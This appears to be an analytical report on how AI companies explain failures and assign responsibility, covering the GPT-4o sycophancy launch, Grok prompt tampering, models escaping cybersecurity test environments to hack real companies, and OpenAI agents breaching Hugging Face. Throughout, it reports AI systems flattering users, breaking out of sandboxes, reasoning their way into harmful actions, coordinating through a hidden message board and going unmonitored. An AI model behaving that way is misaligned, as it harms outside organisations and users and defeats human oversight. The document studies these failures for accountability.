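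Former insiders criticized this choice as soon as the longer post appeared. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the signal shouldn't come from users at all. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up data. The company had a strong reason to keep learning from what users liked. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large gains in daily users. OpenAI also trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between paired answers, the report says.

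OpenAI hasn't disclosed who proposed the new signal or whether anyone warned against it.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI used about 145 words of its longer post to explain what went wrong in training and about 290 to explain why its review failed to stop the update, by a hand count that excludes headings and the general description of its procedures. Anthropic's report on Claude Code, by contrast, had far more on the bug than on the decision. John Pressman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that outsiders couldn't tell from OpenAI's post whether this was a minor deployment error or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought there was enough information to judge the launch, and that the bigger gap was in explaining how the model became sycophantic.

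Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

The evidence against launching the update came from "vibe checks", which were hands-on tests by expert testers. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged it during these tests. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called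 this "the wrong call".

In *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, Carl Franzen (2025) called this the post's most striking admission and wondered why a company would employ expert testers if it gave their judgment less weight than the crowd's. He asked Altman on X but had received no answer when he published. Willison also thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

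The A/B result probably deserved less weight than it got. Engineers had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test counted those same ratings, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked, not that it had been a good idea. The testers judged the model against the *Model Spec* and their own experience, so their evidence was more independent, though harder to express as a number. OpenAI came close to this point when it wrote that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

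How seriously OpenAI should have taken its testers' doubts depends partly on how often they had raised doubts before. The April release was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Ignoring the testers would have been understandable if they had thought every earlier update felt off and users had been happy each time, but reckless if they had never objected before. OpenAI didn't publish that history, so outsiders know that the decision turned out badly but can't tell how unreasonable it was at the time.

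### What OpenAI answered

The post is a much fuller process admission than most, but it doesn't answer all of the five questions.

| Question | OpenAI's answer on 2 May | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company decide? | To launch the update, when it could have held it back | Whether it considered a delay or a longer test |
| When? | The rollout began on 24 April | The date of the decision and the length of the A/B test |
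| Which role decided? | "We" | The role, and who could have refused |
| On what information, against what objection? | Good evaluations and A/B results; some testers felt that something was off | The scores, the number of users in the test, the number of testers who objected and their own words |
| Why? | Users who tried the model liked it | Which measures of liking counted, and by how much the model had improved on them |

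The Georgetown brief, published that July, asks several of the same questions, including who was accountable for authorizing the release and what performance threshold it had to meet. It also asks for any internal reports of sycophantic behavior and notes that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

OpenAI's main promise was to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. Presumably it had not required explicit approval before. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognized safety risks. The testers' doubts therefore reached a decision-maker who had no formal obligation to resolve them, which partly explains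 why they were overridden.

Mowshowitz was "pretty stunned" that behavior hadn't been a blocking concern already. He proposed giving the testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their collective objection would first have to persuade them. He saw OpenAI's new rule as at least a form of this. It is weaker than a veto, though, because OpenAI didn't specify how strong a qualitative signal has to be to block a launch, or who judges it. Someone who hears that a model feels slightly off could still decide that this isn't a blocking concern.

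OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an "alpha" phase for volunteer testers, and write better release notes. It admitted that it hadn't properly announced the April update because it had expected the change to be subtle.

### What employees described later

OpenAI's executives gave a milder account two months later. On 1 July, in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast, the host asked what had happened. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that training on thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic if the balance is wrong. He said "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the problem and OpenAI had caught it fairly early. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said he was proud of how the company had acted. Neither mentioned the testers who had noticed something before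 those users did, or the launch decision that OpenAI had called wrong in May. Although the host didn't ask about either, and a podcast isn't expected to be as thorough as a postmortem, a listener would have learned about a technical imbalance and a quick response.

The New York Times investigation in November contains most of what outsiders know about the internal debate. OpenAI's engineers had created many versions of the update and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. One of these, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated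 users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The article doesn't date Model Behavior's Slack channel, but its order of events suggests that the team opened it before the launch. If so, the people responsible for the vibe check had already identified the problem by name. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate in a narrow sense, because a Slack discussion isn't necessarily a formal finding, and OpenAI did mention earlier discussions of the risk. But it would give readers the impression that the warning was vaguer than it was.

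The investigation also explains the launch more specifically than OpenAI, which had written only about "positive signals" from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for Turley's product team. A flattering chatbot could improve that rate, which mattered to the company's business. On the podcast, Turley had said that OpenAI cared about long-term retention, such as whether someone came back after three months, and did not optimize for time spent. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that people returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

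Later accounts made the dispute sound more dramatic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the Times investigation and says that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritize engagement. The Times article mentions no warning against release. It reports that the team thought the model seemed off and that "performance metrics won out over vibes". The difference matters because an employee can report a problem without asking anyone to stop the launch.

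The Times conducted more than 40 interviews but didn't establish who made the final decision. Turley was overseeing the update and Altman announced it, but the article doesn't attribute the approval to either. Internal records may eventually show who approved it, since 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on subjects including sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

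The investigation also found that OpenAI replaced HH with another sycophantic version, a late-March model known internally as GG. Both of OpenAI's posts described GG as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over its last few updates, which included GG, and The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after they protested. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement for February 2026, officials said in internal meetings that they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

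### How candid the admission was

The people who had pressed OpenAI for a better explanation mostly welcomed the longer post. Willison compared it to "a good outage postmortem". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, respected the company for saying plainly that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI before criticizing it at length. They had good reason to be pleased, because OpenAI could have stopped at its first explanation. Critics had called that post thin, which put pressure on OpenAI to publish more, but they could hardly have demanded details of the testers' objection when they didn't know about it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have been responding to a leak either, since Franzen reported the testers' doubts as a revelation from the post.

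OpenAI's decision to override its reviewers was relatively easy to admit. A feeling that something is slightly off is a weak reason to cancel a launch when every measurement looks good, and most readers can imagine making the same mistake. OpenAI encouraged that view with the phrase "only on the subjective flags". It would have been much harder to publish that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had called the model sycophantic and that the company had released it because more people came back each day.

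The harm also looked limited in early May. OpenAI had removed the update within days, and much of the public reaction was ridicule. Franzen did report that AI researchers and a former OpenAI chief feared the model could hurt people who believed it, and OpenAI itself raised mental health in the post. Since March, Altman and other leaders had also been getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one else ever had. But the public didn't yet know how widespread the problem was. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died, and OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. Those cases extend well beyond the few days when HH was online, so it's impossible to tell from them what that launch caused.

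The decision to restore GG is the best available test of how candid OpenAI was. OpenAI launched the update and restored GG within days, each time accepting some sycophancy for the sake of something it valued. It disclosed its decision to launch the update, which it had already reversed. But the decision to restore GG was still in effect on 2 May, when hundreds of millions of people were using the model, and OpenAI didn't tell them that it had chosen that version partly to keep its gains in mathematics and coding.

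## Missing owners: explanations that name the model, an employee or a contractor

In explaining the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI named no one more specific than "we". Other companies have attributed failures to an employee, an outside contractor or the model itself. Such an explanation can be true without identifying who was responsible for preventing the failure. If the maker of the medicine assistant had bought its training data from a supplier, it could truthfully report that the supplier had deleted the patients' ages. Readers would then know who made the mistake, but not who at the company was supposed to check the data, or whether anyone was.

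The fix depends on whether anyone was responsible for checking the supplier's data. If someone was but did it badly, the company needs to find out why. If no one was, replacing the supplier changes very little, because the next supplier's data will also go unchecked.

### An employee at xAI

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. The next day xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. The company said the change, which instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies. xAI didn't identify the person who made the change or explain how they had done it, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that the company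 didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

xAI was more open about its review rules. In the statement, which IT-Online quoted at length, the company said that it had a code review process for prompt changes and that this process "was circumvented in this incident". It promised extra checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without a review, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change.

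The promise of extra checks implies that at least one employee had been able to change the live prompt of a public chatbot without anyone's approval. Staff were expected to have changes reviewed, but the software evidently didn't enforce this. The employee's action is therefore only part of the explanation. Someone also decided who could edit the prompt and whether the system would accept an unreviewed edit, or nobody had thought about it. The word "unauthorized" also implies that someone could authorize such changes. That person or team would be the behavior owner, but xAI didn't say which role it was.

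The employee's role would matter here, because an engineer who slips past a reviewer is a different problem from an executive whom no reviewer dares to refuse. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wanted companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behavior in response to the news, a regulator or an executive decision. She thought publishing the prompts could be a positive step or "transparency theater". A published prompt shows outsiders what changed, but not who asked for the change.

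All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* reports that this was the second time xAI had publicly acknowledged that an unauthorized change had made Grok produce contentious answers. The article is unsigned and so a weak source, but if it is right, the more important question is who was responsible for closing the gap after the first episode.

Two months later Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed code. It said that on the night of 7 July "an update to an upstream code path for @grok was implemented", which unexpectedly added outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. The old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company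 xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI called this an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

In May, xAI described a person breaking a rule. In July, it wrote that an update "was implemented", without mentioning who implemented it. The July account is the better technical explanation because it gives a time, a duration and a mechanism, but it includes less about the people who write, review and release updates.

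The checks that xAI promised in May also connect the two incidents. If those checks covered only direct edits to the prompt, their owner had defined them too narrowly, because old instructions could enter through the surrounding code without anyone breaking a rule. If they also covered the code, the July update either passed a review or went out without one. Removing the outdated instructions doesn't fix any of these problems.

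### A testing partner

In 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack fictional companies in closed simulations reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organizations. The tests used environments built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that several AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and published the cases it found on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar breaches in the following week. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

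The immediate cause was much the same in each case, with internet access on when it should have been off, but the companies divided the responsibility differently.

| Account | The partner's part | The company's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding" between the two companies left internet access on | Checks that both sides missed; fixes approached "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
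| Meta, 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | None in its statement; a full retrospective to follow |
| Anthropic, 31 August | A misconfiguration in the partner's environment | Reliance on a single layer of defense; too little monitoring of outside tests |
| Google, 18 September | Irregular has changed its testing processes | Its own safety checks worked as intended |

*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes a Meta statement that names the contractor, Irregular, first and the model second. According to the statement, Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet, and the model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Irregular accepts that internet access was available unintentionally, so the statement is accurate but incomplete. Meta learned of the breach only when Irregular told it, which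 suggests that nobody at Meta was watching the test closely enough to notice. Running the model with weaker protections also had to be Meta's own decision, and a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned the company's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails during model evaluation", meaning who had agreed to it.

Google accepted the least responsibility. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the company had worked with its partner on the changes "they've now made" to their testing, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had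 worked. But before it stopped, Gemini had guessed a password and entered a real company's system. If the check that worked was Gemini stopping itself, it worked only after the break-in, which on Google's account was the partner's job to prevent.

Anthropic accepted much more responsibility in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It wrote that it and Irregular could each have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped. It also faulted its own prompt, which falsely told Claude that there was no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret it had to retrieve. Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

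Even so, Anthropic's phrase "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is a generous promise to fix everything, but it doesn't settle who had been responsible for closing the connection. The word "misunderstanding" comes closer to answering that. The two organizations apparently had different ideas about whether a test was connected to the internet, and nobody had to confirm it before the test began. In its list of lessons, Irregular promises a clearer process for "documenting and aligning" with customers on how each test is set up, which fits this reading.

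A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". Since April the company had been working to protect its own systems, and it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The post also said that Anthropic's internal security posture hadn't contributed to the July incidents. That can be consistent with a failure of operational security, because no model broke out of Anthropic's own systems. Together, the two statements describe a typical missing owner. Anthropic had assigned people to protect its own systems, and Irregular ran the tests outside them, but nobody in particular seems to have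 been responsible for the connection between the two.

The new rules close only part of this gap. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in its environment before a test, to confirm that each challenge can be solved, and to monitor every run live. The most important check is whether the internet is really off. The rule is that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but it doesn't specify who should verify it. Presumably the testers should, but a similar assumption may have caused the original misunderstanding.

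Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether anyone had collected the network logs of these tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He wrote that he was asking again because Anthropic's reply of 24 August hadn't addressed the matter. The logs had gone unexamined for a long time. The earliest incident in the July report dated from April, and Anthropic later found one from January that its first search had missed.

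### The contractor's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, explains how one of the contractor's fictional companies came to share a name with a real one. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but they missed this one through what the contractor called "human oversight", meaning a mistake. Irregular added that the real domain wasn't widely known, and concluded that it should recheck names continuously because people keep registering new domains.

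Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these three different explanations implied a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that only one could be the operative cause. If the engineers overlooked a domain that already existed, someone did a check badly. If the domain appeared later, the check may have been sound when it was done, and the failure was that nobody had to repeat it. Rechecking names would directly fix only the second problem. Woodward also complained that Irregular gave no dates or named owners for its corrective measures.

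Irregular's account and Anthropic's also differ on the instructions. Irregular wrote that the model's instructions in this test included the internal addresses where it should find its target. Anthropic wrote that none of its prompts defined which systems were in scope. Both may be true, because a prompt can list a target's address without forbidding access to other systems. But neither company fully explained which of them was responsible for setting the boundary.

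Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a customer releases a model. It described this as background, not as a cause, but the tight schedule might have made repeated checks inconvenient. The customers presumably had some say in those deadlines.

### The model

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of model alignment (the harness is the software around a model). The company thought Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic had added two faults in the model's own conduct to its explanation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

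The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while insisting in its written reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way toward the belief that let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

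These experiments justify naming the model as a cause, but they also weaken any account that relies on a model's restraint. One of Anthropic's models had stopped on its own when it realized its target was real, and in July the company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns, that model continued the attack, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Google's Gemini is a different system and may be more consistent, but stopping once, or even three times, doesn't establish that a model will always stop.

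Anthropic's August post also gives unusual detail about the people behind the model's training. A badly built reinforcement learning environment, or practice task, can reward cheating. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It refers to "environment owners" who had to test and repair their work. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

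This comes closer to assigning responsibility than anything else Anthropic published about the incidents, because it describes a role, a warning and a wrong judgment. Its connection to the break-ins is unproven, however. Anthropic suspected that its imperfect quality control had contributed, but it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the behavior hadn't become more common during training. The account also mentions owners only for training environments, not for the test environments where the incidents happened.

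OpenAI created a separate reporting category for its models' behavior. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In August it had published a technical report about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the wiki episode didn't involve a break-in. On 16 September OpenAI published six misalignment reports, with deadlines of 6 and 12 business days.

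Those deadlines are close to ones OpenAI had already accepted by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to authorities, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of those categories, so OpenAI had a fair case that misalignment without measurable harm needed a standard.

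A deadline determines how soon a company reports, not whether it identifies who was responsible. The term "misalignment" also frames the incident as being about the model from the start. In the wiki case, a full admission of process failures would include who gave the agents access to outside websites, who was supposed to monitor what they wrote there, and who decided not to tell the public. A company could describe the agents' behavior in great detail and leave all of this out.

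### When nobody foresaw the behavior

AI companies can reasonably reply that a company can assign an owner only to a problem it has imagined, and that a new model may do something nobody has imagined. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the break-ins. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Irregular reported that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. On this view, "the model did something new" may be the whole explanation, and looking for a responsible person would mean inventing one afterwards. The Uber case, in which prosecutors charged the safety driver, shows how unfair that can be.

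The reply is fairly convincing about the details, since nobody could reasonably have predicted that Mythos 5 would take the year 2026 on a computer's clock as proof that its surroundings were staged. It is less convincing about the general behavior, because Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe but not a new kind of misalignment.

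Preventing the incidents also didn't require predicting what the model would do. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and someone could have checked the isolation without knowing how Claude reasons. Similarly, xAI could have stopped unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt in May 2025 without guessing what they would make Grok talk about.

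Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by making people responsible for an environment or a process instead of a list of behaviors. The owner of a test environment would be accountable for whether it is sealed, whatever the model inside does. Anthropic's environment owners already have a similar duty for training. Such an owner could still miss a rare event in thousands of transcripts, and would deserve some understanding, but outsiders would know whom to ask about the logs.

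The reply also holds only if nobody had warned Anthropic of the risk of such an incident. Casar had asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had done so, and listed this among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully. If someone had warned it, the incidents were foreseen, and the question would be who received the warning and what they did with it.

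## Rushed timelines: the OpenAI report of August 2026 and employees' accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter post about the incident. Neither mentions a deadline. The evidence that haste contributed comes from named and anonymous employees and from emails that reporters saw.

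A timeline becomes an organizational failure when a company sets a launch date before a check is complete and then shortens, weakens or skips the check to keep the date. The maker of the medicine assistant did this when it cut a two-week A/B test to three days for a trade fair. A release can be fast without being rushed, and many companies plan launches months ahead without harm, provided a bad test result can still delay the launch.

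### What staff saw before the break-in

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI was promising "a thorough review" with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, followed by "a technical report". OpenAI wrote in its introduction that the report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and that a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents was continuing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that review by late November.

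The technical report still contains several facts about what people saw and did in the weeks before the break-in.

| Date | What staff saw or did | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Which team it was, and whom it told |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop | Their reasons, and who accepted the advice |
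| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, and took it offline | Whether anyone argued for a longer halt to the tests |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | Who approved the restart, and on what conditions |

The entry for 27 June is the most specific. It records the role of the staff involved, what they advised and when, and that they already knew agents were using the message board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* simplified this slightly by reporting that on-call staff "determined" the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI's word was "advised", which leaves open whether somebody else made the decision.

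The advice may have been reasonable, since the evaluation was meant to find out whether models could hack, and signs of hacking wouldn't necessarily have alarmed anyone. But the staff had found agents using an internal system as a route through the network, which nobody had assigned them to do. OpenAI could have settled the matter by explaining in a sentence what the staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning verbatim, and none of the employees' reasoning.

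OpenAI also wrote that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. This information didn't reach the people who needed it to judge how serious the July compromise was. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

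OpenAI attributes the June judgment to the staff on call and says their leaders didn't know. It doesn't explain who designed the process for informing those leaders. A reader could conclude that the staff were mainly at fault, though they may have followed the rules they had.

The long table of key events at the end of the report includes the alert of 19 July, which led OpenAI to discover its part in the break-in, but not the alert of 27 June, after which the evaluation continued. The timeline in the shorter post also omits the June alert. The report's main text describes that alert, so OpenAI didn't hide it, but anyone relying on either timeline would miss the clearest opportunity to stop the evaluation.

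Outside reviewers could not easily fill the gap either. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the research organizations METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period starts after the May sighting, the June advice and the 5 July discovery.

### Who could stop a run

OpenAI was more candid in its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), than in the technical report. In the report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have" done so. OpenAI thereby accepted that staff ought to have responded earlier, whereas in the report it conceded only that an earlier response was possible. It also admitted a process failure in the post, writing that weaknesses in how it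 responded to and escalated early warning signs "also contributed to this incident". Forlini and Axios both quoted the milder sentence from the report.

As part of its remedies, OpenAI promised to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who holds the "decision rights" for pausing or ending a run, isolating systems and approving a restart. Presumably it hadn't made these responsibilities clear before. If so, the June advice and the July restart were partly due to that lack of clarity, and the evaluation could have continued without anyone being overruled. But OpenAI doesn't say who had the authority at the time, or whether the people on call believed they could stop a run themselves.

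Under one new rule, responders are expected to pause an activity when monitoring systems raise an alert of the most severe kind, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The June alert was genuine, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause the run.

However, the rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe. The alert first reported port sweeping, in which a program probes other machines for ways to connect, and a security team might well rank that low. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August. If it sets them in advance, staff won't have to weigh an alarming signal against the inconvenience of stopping while a test is running. Error budgets are attractive mainly for the same reason.

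OpenAI mentions time mostly when describing the repairs. The company paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and held back its largest planned training run. It wrote that these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Earlier versions of these safeguards would also have taken time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that was a reason for not having them.

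### Emails about monitoring

A New York Times investigation published on 29 September offered a possible reason. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time.

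This is the most direct evidence of a rushed timeline in the 2025 and 2026 incidents described so far, but different parts of the story rest on different kinds of evidence. The table below sorts the claims by their support, using OpenAI's August post and the full article as reprinted by DT Next.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read the models' written reasoning didn't run on the evaluations in the incident | OpenAI |
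| Two employees warned executives about monitoring during tests | Emails that reporters saw |
| Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time | Unclear: the emails, the two employees, or both |
| OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols in response | The two employees, unnamed |
| Employees asked about weaknesses in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | Messages that reporters saw |
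| OpenAI brushed such questions aside or acted too slowly | Two employees, unnamed |
| The release schedule caused the break-in | Nobody directly |

The third row matters most for the question of haste. The reporters attribute the warning to messages they viewed but give no source for the executives' reply. They refer to "exchanges" between employees and executives, which suggests that the reply was in writing. If it was, the reporters saw the executives give a deadline as the reason for not slowing down. If the reply came from the two employees' memory, it is still first-hand testimony, but they may have simplified what the executives told them.

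OpenAI's admission in August that its monitors hadn't covered these evaluations makes the warning more credible. If the employees meant the same kind of monitoring, they had worried about something close to the gap that OpenAI later described. The company estimated that the monitoring system it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert alone might not have been enough, though, because the one on 27 June hadn't stopped the evaluation.

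The connection to a launch date is weaker. Most of the agents' activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on that model's tests. OpenAI later released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. A rush to test one model could also have left the shared testing systems poorly monitored for every other model, but neither OpenAI nor the Times has shown that this happened.

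Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said OpenAI was evolving its security practices as models became more capable but recognized "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article contains no specific denial that the executives wrote or said what the employees reported. OpenAI may have chosen not to discuss internal emails, especially with a newspaper that is suing it for copyright infringement, as the reporters disclose.

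The employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. OpenAI has published less than this about who was in charge. The article describes the people who answered the two employees only as executives, so it's unclear whether Brockman or Stuckey was among them.

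### Employees who gave their names

On 3 October David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for handling severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary.

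Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A deadline seems less dangerous to a company that expects to find and repair problems after launch, so it has less reason to delay for another week of tests. When a fault reaches users, the short testing period can look like part of the method.

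Some faults appear only when millions of people use a model, which is a good argument for iterative deployment. But in the July incident, the agents did their damage during a test, before any public release, so OpenAI could not have learned about the problem from users first. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like the nuclear industry and aviation, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

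Pace also affects whether employees can change anything. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports Robinson's view that he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but that the company's speed had made this nearly impossible. Someone preparing safety reports for one launch after another has little time to argue for a new approach to launches.

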